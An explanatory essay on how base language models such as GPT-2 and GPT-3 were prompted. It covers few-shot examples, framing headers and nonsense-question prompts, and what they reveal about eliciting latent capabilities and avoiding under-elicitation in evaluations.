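# What base-model prompting tricks teach about capability elicitation

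## What is a base model, and why did it need special prompts?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, with no further training to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers still build one as the first stage of making a chatbot, but from 2019 until early 2022 most people who used a large language model were using a base model directly. They had to write text whose likely continuation was the answer they wanted. Their tricks included putting a cue word at the end of an article or inventing a page header, and some of these raised a model's test scores substantially without changing the model. A capable model can therefore score poorly if the prompt is badly chosen.

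### Predicting and sampling

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training needs no human labels because the source text contains the right answer. At each position, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the true next token (about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, about 2.3 if it was 10%). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty.

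A model minimises this penalty by matching the frequencies in the text, whether or not the text is accurate or skilful. If seven in ten pages of some kind get a fact wrong, the best prediction for a page of that kind gives the wrong version a 70% probability, even when the model has stored the right version from other text.

A user supplies a prompt, which is the text for the model to continue. The software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. Sampling means picking a token at random according to these probabilities. The software can adjust them by dividing the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature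 before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, and higher ones make the probabilities more even. A temperature of 0.5 is equivalent to squaring each probability and rescaling, which raises "all" to 59%. At 0.1, it rises to 95%. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

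### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model could do some translation, question answering and summarising without training on those tasks, "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". The accompanying paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gives the reasoning. Web pages contain tasks that people have already done. For instance, an article may quote a French sentence and then give the English. A model that predicts such pages well has to learn something about the task, and the right opening text should then bring it out.

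The clearest early example is Radford and colleagues' summarising experiment with GPT-2. Internet users write "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", before a brief summary of a long post. The researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had GPT-2 generate 100 tokens after each one, and kept the first three sentences. They scored the results with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. The average over three ROUGE measures was 21.40 with the cue and 15.03 without it.

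Adding "TL;DR:" therefore raised the score by 6.4 points. The low score without this cue was weak evidence of how well GPT-2 could summarise, because the natural continuation of a news article is seldom a summary. But even with the cue, GPT-2 summarised poorly, often focusing on the end of the article or confusing details such as how many cars were in a crash. For comparison, three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98, and a system trained for summarising scored 32.75.

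Another result from the same paper supports this point. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, and most of its errors were plausible continuations of the sentence but not words that could end it. The input didn't indicate that the missing word was the last one. A crude filter that ruled out very common words such as "the" raised the score to 63.24%. About ten points of what looked like failure to understand the passages came from missing information about the test's format.

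GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion weights and the same training objective. OpenAI gave outside users access to it over the internet, and many of them learned that a base model doesn't reliably do what it is asked. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give two examples. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When given "Translate to French: The small dog", it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

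*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing three more requests for stories. It responded to a question about what a list does in a piece of code with four multiple-choice options and no answer. These are reasonable predictions, since a lone request for a story probably comes from a list of writing exercises, and a bare question about code could well come from an exam paper, where options follow. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying the model was guessing at a pattern as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

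Ouyang and colleagues note that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so its failures don't show that it couldn't read code. With the same weights and prompt, it gave an answer in one sample and a list of options in another. They also warn that some other poor GPT-3 answers they print do not fully reflect its ability, because nothing in the prompt had put it into a "question answering" mode.

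Users responded by writing prompts that made unwanted continuations less likely. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) gives the example of the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is that the model writes a second French sentence, since nothing in the prompt rules out a longer passage. It helps to add a line break after the sentence, use quotation marks, or change the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English". It is more reliable to label the first line "French:" and end the prompt with the label "English:", because hardly anything except a translation makes sense next. Putting a few solved examples before the real question (a few-shot prompt, as opposed to a zero-shot prompt, which has none) also narrows the possibilities.

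In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its service. InstructGPT was GPT-3 after instruction tuning, which is further training that makes a model answer requests instead of just continuing text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had. ChatGPT came out that November, and most people who tried it had never seen a base model.

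### The mixture account

Reynolds and McDonell offer a way of thinking about all this. The model's output is not a forecast of how one particular person would continue the prompt. It is a distribution over how anyone who might have written the prompt would continue it. Write c for a possible context, meaning the type of document, the task, and the skill of the author. Then

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(c | prompt) × P(answer | c, prompt),

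where the sum runs over all the contexts c that could have produced the prompt. The first factor says how much weight each context gets, and the second how likely the answer is within it.

By Bayes' rule, the weight on a context c is proportional to P(c) × P(prompt | c), where P(c) is how common the context is in the training text and P(prompt | c) is how likely such a context is to contain this prompt. P(c) is the model's distributional prior, its default expectation of what kind of text it is continuing. Context inference is the update from this prior to the weights, given the prompt.

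Suppose that only two kinds of author could have written a page of questions and answers. Careful authors answer correctly 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. If the model assigns a 10% probability to a careful author based on the prompt, the chance of a correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%. Suppose we then add a header that is 36 times as likely to appear above careful work as above careless work. The odds of a careful author rise from 1 to 9 to 36 to 9, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The chance of a correct answer becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. The header raises this chance without adding any facts about the question or changing the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training.

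Other headers give other figures:

| How many times likelier the header is under careful authors | Weight on "careful" | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (uninformative) | 10% | 27% |
| 9 | 50% | 55% |
| 36 | 80% | 76% |
| 360 | 98% | 88% |

Accuracy never passes 90%, however strong the header, because the best available author is right only 90% of the time. A prompt that works only through context inference cannot supply an ability that is absent from every context in the mixture. Adding words that careless authors use just as often doesn't help either (first row of the table).

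Greedy decoding (temperature zero) makes the effect more abrupt. If the right answer to a question has a probability of 27%, and a popular misconception shared by the careless authors has nearly all of the remaining probability, greedy decoding returns the misconception every time. The model then scores zero on that question however often the evaluator repeats it. The header raises the right answer's probability to 76%, so greedy decoding returns it every time.

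Some prompts work on the second factor instead. Including a relevant fact in the prompt makes the right answer more likely under every kind of author. Leaving room for intermediate steps before the answer may do the same. A single change of wording can affect both factors, so it is hard to tell from a better score alone which one changed.

The mathematical form of this account comes from *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021), which a later survey, *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), credits as the first to interpret a model's use of examples in this way. The paper writes the sum as an integral over hidden "concepts", each of which governs how a document unfolds. It proves that as examples accumulate in a prompt, the weight concentrates on the concept they share, provided that concept is distinct enough from the others.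 The proof assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly. The experiments used small models and artificial text generated from a known mixture, and the mixture structure was crucial to the effect. These results are good evidence that the mechanism can arise from next-token prediction, but much weaker evidence about GPT-3, whose training text was not generated from a defined list of concepts.

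There is also evidence against the strict version. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that language models violate the martingale property. Roughly, when observations are interchangeable, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to make after seeing more. The formula is therefore better treated as a model of the behaviour than as a description of the computation inside the network. It still makes predictions that experiments can check, most importantly that a header with no useful information can raise accuracy.

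### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that scores it below what it can do. In the worked example, an evaluator who reports 27% has badly under-elicited the model, and one who finds the header and reports 76% has still under-elicited it somewhat. The gap between either score and the model's true 90% reflects a latent capability, which is an ability the trained model has but does not show under the prompt used. In a real test, the evaluator would not know the 90% figure.

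Reynolds and McDonell suggest a partial check. They noticed that when GPT-3 failed at translation without examples, it often hadn't attempted the task. Instead, it had written more French, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. An unattempted task suggests that the prompt may have failed. They recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without such cases. However, the check misses cases where the model imitates a careless author, because it then attempts the task and gets it wrong.

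Underestimating a model's abilities matters little for most uses, but it matters more in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could give substantial help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack. A developer who trusts a score that is too low may release the model or leave off safeguards, believing that the model lacks an ability it has. Someone who later finds a better prompt can then use that ability without those safeguards, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot withdraw them.

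Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It fine-tuned the model adversarially, training it further as someone seeking to cause harm might, and compared the result with existing open models that it had not trained further. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing model came close, and OpenAI concluded that the release would not be a significant advance. This comparison was cautious because if the existing models had abilities that their default scores hid, gpt-oss-120b's real advantage was even smaller. The more serious risk was underestimating gpt-oss-120b, which the adversarial fine-tuning made less likely.

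## Do examples in a prompt teach a task or identify it?

Solved examples in a prompt can help a base model by showing it which familiar task the user wants, or by teaching it something new. If they only identify the task, a low score without them reflects under-elicitation, but if they teach, the model couldn't do the task without them. The evidence favors identification for translation and question answering. Large models do learn something from the prompt when a task uses an invented rule, though often less than their scores suggest.

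### What examples did for GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They gave each task with no examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once, usually 10 to 100. They drew the examples from the task's training data where it had any, and kept the model's weights fixed. Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for improvement that comes from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights.

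The largest model's scores show how much the effect varied. The translation score is BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC Challenge) | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
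| Factual questions (WebQuestions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 21.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gap between having examples and having none often grew with the size of the model.

GPT-2 lost about ten points on the LAMBADA test because nothing indicated that the missing word ended the sentence. Brown and colleagues addressed this by showing GPT-3 example passages that each ended in a blank, an arrow and a single word. Many such examples raised the score by ten points, but one example lowered it, perhaps because the model needed several to recognize the pattern. GPT-3 probably learned from these examples that the answer was one word long, rather than how to understand passages.

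WebQuestions provides stronger evidence. One of its questions asks what school Burne Hogarth founded (the School of Visual Arts). Solved examples about other people and places don't contain that fact, so if GPT-3 answers correctly only after seeing them, it must already have had the fact. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of the expected answers, were unfamiliar to GPT-3. On that reading, the 27-point gain came from knowledge that GPT-3 already had but the zero-shot prompt failed to bring out.

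Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns tasks from the prompt or recognizes tasks it learned in training. Their title, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", suggests that it learns them from the prompt, which Reynolds and McDonell describe as the common interpretation. But the paper describes a spectrum from recognizing a familiar task in a new format to learning a skill from nothing. Brown and colleagues thought the ability to translate clearly had to come from training. They thought unscrambling words and using made-up words were the tasks most likely to be learned from the prompt, because GPT-3 could rarely unscramble words without examples and such artificial tasks were unlikely to be in its training text. Their argument has to rest mostly on the tasks being artificial, because failure without examples is weak evidence by itself. It would also wrongly imply that GPT-3 learned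 the answers to WebQuestions from the prompt.

### The translation experiment

Reynolds and McDonell argued that a handful of sentence pairs is far too little to teach anyone French. If the examples only tell the model to translate, a clearer prompt with no examples should do just as well. They tried two such prompts. One was the bare layout of "French:" and "English:" labels described earlier, and the other followed a French phrase with "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:".

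They ran these on two smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and reran the prompts from the original paper. The scores are in BLEU.

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| Original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, one example | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Original format, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Bare layout, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Bare layout, one example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
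| Bare layout, ten examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

Curie scored 5.4 points higher with the bare layout and no examples than with the original format and ten examples. Adding ten examples to the bare layout raised Curie's score by only 0.1 points, so examples helped very little once the prompt made the task clear.

The original zero-shot score was also low because of the prompt's format. Brown and colleagues used a question asking for the translation of a sentence, while their prompts with examples put an equals sign after the French. Part of the published gain from examples may therefore come from the equals sign.

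Adding one example to the bare layout lowered its score by 5.7 points on Curie and 5.5 on Babbage. Reynolds and McDonell found in the outputs that the model was treating the example's content as relevant, as if the two French sentences belonged to one continuous story. This makes sense if the model is inferring what kind of text it is in. Two sentences under alternating labels could easily come from the same text, but ten unrelated ones could hardly be anything except a list of separate translations. The drop is harder to explain if examples mainly teach the task, because a correct translation shouldn't make the model translate worse.

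The experiment has serious limits. It covers one task in one direction, and on Babbage the bare layout scored lower than the original format with ten examples. The best published score for a model with 13 billion weights, the size the researchers took Curie to be, was 38.3 with 64 examples. That is higher than any score in the table, and they couldn't rerun it because of restrictions on OpenAI's service. Their reruns also scored well below some published results (24.1 against 31.4 with one example), so the model or the settings must have differed.

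Curie's size is uncertain, but Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) estimate it at about 6.7 billion weights in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. The published 64-example score for that size is 36.4, which is still higher than the score for the bare layout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the published zero-shot scores were much too low, but it doesn't show that examples were useless. Reynolds and McDonell add that simple format changes could improve most of the worst zero-shot prompts in the original paper, especially for question answering, but they give scores only for translation.

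### Failing a task and never attempting it

Reynolds and McDonell use the term "catastrophic failures" for the zero-shot cases they saw in which GPT-3 wrote more French or a row of blanks. A BLEU score doesn't show these failures separately because it covers the whole dataset, so a page of good translations mixed with untranslated French can score the same as a page of mediocre translations.

This is why they advise reporting benchmark scores with and without such cases. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions without examples and gets 45 right, and with examples attempts all 100 and gets 75 right. Its score rises from 45% to 75%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts stays at 75%, so the examples raised the score by getting it to attempt more questions. If it had got only 30 of the 60 right without examples, its accuracy on attempted questions would have risen from 50% to 75%,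 and the examples would have done more than identify the task.

Reynolds and McDonell predicted that if outputs that didn't attempt a translation were excluded, GPT-3's scores with no examples and with 64 would become similar or even equal, while its score with one example would be lower than both. They never tested this. The comparison would also be imperfect, because a model may attempt mainly the questions it finds easy, which would inflate its zero-shot accuracy.

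### Examples with the wrong answers

If examples teach a task, wrong answers in them should make the model much worse at it. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in the examples with ones picked at random from the allowed set, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, each with two ways of reading off an answer. They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but ran the two largest models on only six. A prompt normally held 16 examples.

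Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Examples usually helped even when every label was wrong. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of its gain on multiple choice. It lost nearly 10 points on classification but still did better than with no examples.

Min and colleagues then removed other features of the examples to find out what was helping. Replacing the inputs with sentences from unrelated text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Listing inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, worked about as well as giving no examples, or worse. The examples therefore helped by showing the kind of text, the possible answers and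 the layout. Scores rose little with more than eight examples.

They took this as support for Reynolds and McDonell's view, and concluded that a model's zero-shot capacity can be much greater than its zero-shot accuracy. But they disagreed that examples are unnecessary, arguing that examples are the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do. That seems right as practical advice. Somebody had to think of the bare translation layout, and a tester with a less familiar task may not find its equivalent.

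But the result averages over tasks that the models mostly knew. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points, and Min and colleagues cite later work in which systematically reversed labels hurt performance substantially. More importantly, a model that ignores the labels when it already knows the task might still be able to use them when it doesn't.

### The Bayesian account

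The mixture formula explains why random labels do so little harm. Xie and colleagues, who derived the formula for in-context learning, use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The model's training data contains many short biographies that go from name to nationality to occupation. Each example is more likely under that pattern than under other patterns, so the pattern gains weight and the model answers "Polish".

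In their derivation, the weight of a rival pattern relative to the right one is multiplied by about exp(n × r) after n examples, where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. When r is negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially. For example, if a rival starts out 100 times as probable as the right pattern and r = −0.5, its relative weight falls to 100 × e⁻⁵, or about 0.7, after 10 examples and to less than 0.005 after 20.

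But prompts are unlike ordinary documents. A biography doesn't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and each such jump makes the task harder to infer. Xie and colleagues' proof therefore requires each example to provide enough information about the task to outweigh this effect. In their experiments on artificial text, the order of the examples mattered, and a prompt with no examples sometimes did better than one with a few, which resembles the drop in translation scores after a single example.

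When a prompt contains film reviews randomly labeled "positive" or "negative", the reviews and the label words still make sentiment classification far more likely than any other task. Random labels fit the usual and reversed meanings of "positive" equally well, so the model can ignore them and still answer well by relying on its distributional prior, which strongly favors the usual meaning.

The account also explains why identification needs so few examples. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a later result that bounds the error by log(N)/τ, where N is the number of patterns in the mixture and τ is the length of the prompt. Going from a thousand possible tasks to a million only doubles log(N), so a prompt twice as long gives the same bound. A few dozen sentence pairs can therefore identify "translate French" among a very large number of tasks, though they contain too few words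 to teach a French vocabulary.

However, the theory is a weaker test of the two readings than it looks, because Xie and colleagues assume that the right pattern is among those the model learned in training. Their proof covers how a model finds a task it has already learned, but not what happens when the task is new.

### Evidence that models learn from examples

Reversing every label gives the model evidence against its prior instead of no evidence. Wei and colleagues reversed the example labels in six binary classification tasks, using 16 examples per answer, but scored the models against the true labels. A model that ignored the examples would keep its normal accuracy, say 90%, while one that followed them perfectly would drop to 10%.

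Small models hardly changed. The largest GPT-3 fell to about chance but not below it, which is consistent with what Min and colleagues had found. Later and larger models fell well below chance. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned successor of GPT-3, dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31%, so instruction tuning wasn't necessary for the effect. The instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have made them rely more on the ordinary meanings of words.

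Another 2023 study, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, averaged over 100 runs and found that reversing the labels usually made performance significantly worse when the model could do the task with normal labels. The idea that labels hardly matter thus came partly from using random labels and partly from testing models that were too small.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words, so that "foo" stood for negative and "bar" for positive. A model could learn what these labels meant only from the examples in the prompt. Accuracy fell a lot in small models but very little in large ones. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM stayed near chance, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above it.

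This is learning from the prompt, but perhaps not much. A model that already distinguishes positive from negative reviews only has to infer which label goes with which sentiment, and a single reliable example would settle that. One can even describe reversed labels as a familiar task with "not" added. A cleaner case is linear classification, which Wei and colleagues also tried with meaningless labels. The input is a list of numbers, and the label depends on whether a weighted sum of them passes a threshold. The model can't have learned the rule in advance, so it has to infer it, at least approximately, from the examples. Large enough models could do this too.

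Research on models' internals suggests that identification and learning happen together. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) studied attention heads, which carry information between parts of the text. Some heads moved the model's internal state toward the region that represents the task and its possible labels. Others rotated the state within that region toward the correct label. By disabling heads and altering the inputs, they found evidence that the two groups do separate jobs.

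*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) is about internal task representations that researchers can transfer from one prompt to another. When they restore such a representation, a model can do the task without instructions or examples. This shows that a model can store what it got from the examples in a compact internal state. It doesn't show whether the model already knew that content or learned it from the prompt, since a new mapping such as "foo means negative" would also fit into such a state.

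### One curve for both

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the whole process as a contest between a behavior the model rarely shows and its default. Write p for the probability that the model gives the answer matching the unusual behavior, and N for the number of examples. Then

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γ × N^(1−α).

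Here b is the starting log-odds, which is very negative for a behavior the model considers unlikely. The constant γ is the strength of the evidence in each example, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. With made-up values of b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the unusual behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
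| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

A tester who stopped at four examples would conclude that the model had barely responded to them. If b were −8, reaching 50% would take 64 examples.

Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve mainly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. The model had to say whether it would make a given statement, after seeing up to 128 examples of how a particular character answered, such as someone who believes life has no meaning. They also used activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log-odds, so the model should need fewer examples to switch, and they found that it did. On held-out data, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98.

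Steering uses no worked examples, so if it can produce part of their effect, that part must come from raising the weight of something the model already represents. But Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviors that a capable model should be able to produce. They also worked with small models, considered two alternatives at a time, and fitted four constants to averaged behavior, so the close fit doesn't show that every gain from examples works this way.

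They got similar curves on a task that does involve learning, in which the sentiment labels for financial news had swapped meanings. So a sudden rise in accuracy after dozens of examples doesn't show whether the model is learning a task or identifying one. In Bayesian terms there is no sharp line between the two, because learning an odd rule amounts to finding a hypothesis that had a very low prior. The remaining difference is whether the model could have represented the hypothesis before it saw the prompt.

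### Which tasks fit which reading

A useful question is what information the model would need from the examples in order to succeed.

| Task | What the examples supply | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | The task and the layout | Identification |
| Factual questions | The expected style of answer | Identification |
| Sentiment with ordinary labels | The kind of text, the labels and the layout | Mostly identification |
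| Sentiment with reversed or meaningless labels | Which label has which meaning | Known concept, new mapping |
| Linear classification with meaningless labels | The rule itself | Learning |

The number of examples a model can benefit from fits this division fairly well. Scores with ordinary labels barely improved after eight examples in Min and colleagues' experiments. With meaningless labels, larger models kept gaining more from extra examples than smaller ones did.

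It is less clear whether examples teach arithmetic or only identify it as the task. GPT-3 got 65.5% of three-digit additions right with one example and 80.2% with many. Brown and colleagues found only 17 of the 2,000 problems in the training text, so the model wasn't mostly reciting answers. But an example such as 48 plus 76 doesn't show how to carry a digit, and the largest GPT-3 with no examples did significantly better than any smaller version with many. Brown and colleagues say the examples must at least help the model recognize the task, and the examples may do no more than that.

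Results on the word puzzles, the main candidates for real learning, are also mixed. For the puzzle with inserted symbols, the prompt asked GPT-3 to unscramble the letters, although they were already in the right order. A single example raised its score from 8.3% to 45.4%, and one example is more likely to clear up a misleading instruction than to teach a skill. On words with their letters rotated, where the instruction was accurate, the score rose from 3.7% to 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with many, which looks more like learning. On reversed words, a hundred examples did not help.

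Some failures fit neither reading. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with 32 examples, when guessing would give 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. We can't tell from the score whether the model lacked the ability or they hadn't found a prompt that would bring it out.

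## Why did a fake document change how well a model performed?

A base model continues a document at the level of skill the document suggests, so a prompt that looks like the start of expert work can bring out better answers than a bare question, while a careless or silly opening can bring out worse ones. Users noticed this in 2020 with stories and trick questions, where quality is hard to measure. A small chess model provided better evidence in 2024. After a string of random opening moves, it won 17% of games, and 43% when a researcher shifted its internal state toward that of games between strong players. On at least one task, however, the framing made no difference.

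### Writing the first lines

Brown and colleagues could not get GPT-3 to score above chance on a word-meaning test. According to Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who began experimenting with the model in June 2020, better prompts can raise the score above 70%. To find such prompts, Gwern suggested imagining that a person had already written the text you want and asking what its first few sentences would be. To get a simple summary, for instance, the prompt might begin with someone explaining that their second grader had asked what a passage means.

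A title and an author's name were sometimes enough to get GPT-3 to imitate a writer. When the prompt contained an announcement of a new essay by Gwern and the address of Gwern's website, GPT-3 wrote a convincing imitation. The names of other well-known bloggers also worked. Gwern had expected to need fine-tuning to get such imitations.

Parodies were harder. GPT-3 would start one and then drift into one-line reviews of famous novels, or into fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. A web page that mentions a parody could plausibly contain any of these. Gwern solved this by writing the first two or three sentences of an example parody. GPT-3 then finished it and wrote dozens more.

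The "masterful French translator" prompt in Reynolds and McDonell's experiment uses the same method. Prompts like this can specify the task, as solved examples do, and also suggest how good the author is.

Arram Sabeti tried to isolate the second effect in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*. He gave GPT-3 the same invented title and author each time and changed only the line above them. The four versions of that line introduced "an award winning short story", a short story, a story by somebody who hoped readers would "plz enjoy" it, and a story from fanfiction.net. He dropped four outputs that weren't stories and kept the first five stories from each prompt.

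The award-winning stories had more ambitious sentences, and the fanfiction.net ones had more spelling and grammar mistakes. The mixture account predicts this, because bad spelling is a correct prediction for text from some websites. But Sabeti judged the stories himself, knew which prompt had produced each one, and had ranked the prompts in advance, so the test is a good illustration of the account but fairly weak evidence for it.

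### The nonsense questions

In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 a well-known series of trick questions. He used the prompt OpenAI suggested for question answering. It had five ordinary factual questions, such as who won the World Series in 1995, each followed by a correct answer in a full sentence.

GPT-3 did well on trivia and on much of common sense. Then Lacker asked how many eyes the sun has, and it answered one. It also answered that a quoit has three bonks and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When he asked whether it understood these questions, it answered yes. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to object to a question or admit ignorance.

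Critics drew a stronger conclusion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called such models "cluelessly clueless" after GPT-3 gave a date for the second time Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The researcher Adam Karvonen recounts this criticism in his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* and notes that Hofstadter has since changed his mind.

Another explanation for the answers is that a page of short factual questions with confident answers is probably a quiz, and a quiz hardly ever contains a meaningless question, let alone a reply that the question makes no sense. Some of the wrong answers also show knowledge. Asked who was president of the United States in 1700, GPT-3 named William Penn, and for 1600 it named Queen Elizabeth I. Lacker thought these were good guesses in a sense, since both were in charge of something connected with the future country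 at about the right time. He also warned that his prompt contained no nonsense questions and that a different prompt could change the results drastically.

Nick Cammarata of OpenAI soon showed that GPT-3 could identify nonsense. He added an introduction describing a conversation between a human and "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. He also added two nonsense questions with that reply. Sabeti reran this prompt for *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* and asked about the bonks again. GPT-3 gave "yo" a 36% probability of being the first word of its answer, compared with 17.5% for the next most likely word. At temperature zero, it therefore rejected the question every time, although its weights were the same as when it had answered that there were three bonks.

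Sabeti then extended the prompt to six nonsense examples and tried more questions. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions, accepting only a request for the volume of a square. It accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven it wrongly rejected were questions nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra ate on the day she met Julius Caesar.

The other mistakes show that GPT-3 was relying partly on surface resemblance to the prompt's examples. It at first rejected a question about how a hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both of the "how" questions in the prompt were nonsense, and GPT-3 answered correctly once he added two sensible ones. (His count of 29 includes this corrected answer.) GPT-3 also rejected a question about where people learn to play the piano, and one of his nonsense examples asked where rocks learn to play it.

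Davis (2022), a computer scientist and critic of GPT-3, suspected that the model was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He allowed a third answer, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer. It replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, an odd question that has an answer. It also claimed not to know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but wasn't reliable.

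A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a 2022 post that defended GPT-3 with a similar prompt, objected more generally that telling the model some questions will be nonsense makes the task much easier. Suppose the model normally assigns a one in 10,000 probability to a question being nonsense, and the warning raises this to one in three (both figures are the commenter's guesses). Getting from one in 10,000 to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, takes evidence about 40,000 times as likely if the question is nonsense as if it is sensible. Starting from one in three, the evidence need only be eight times as likely, and a crude cue such as two words that rarely occur together could be enough.

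This is a good objection to treating Cammarata's result as proof of understanding, but it doesn't support the original charge. The prompt changed both how likely nonsense questions were and how the answerer in the text would respond to them. We can't tell from Lacker's results whether GPT-3 failed to detect the nonsense or detected it and predicted a made-up answer anyway. The fairest reading is that GPT-3 had a partial ability to recognize nonsense, which Lacker's prompt hid almost completely. When ChatGPT came out that November, another commenter reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions without any special prompt.

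### Failures from a text adventure

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's criticism of GPT-3 raised a related problem, because they had chosen their questions using a different system. OpenAI had refused to give them access to GPT-3, so they tested questions on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of it, and kept only those the game answered badly. Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, then ran these questions on GPT-3. Marcus and Davis's *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs. GPT-3 therefore succeeded in nearly half the runs, even though AI Dungeon had done badly on all the questions.

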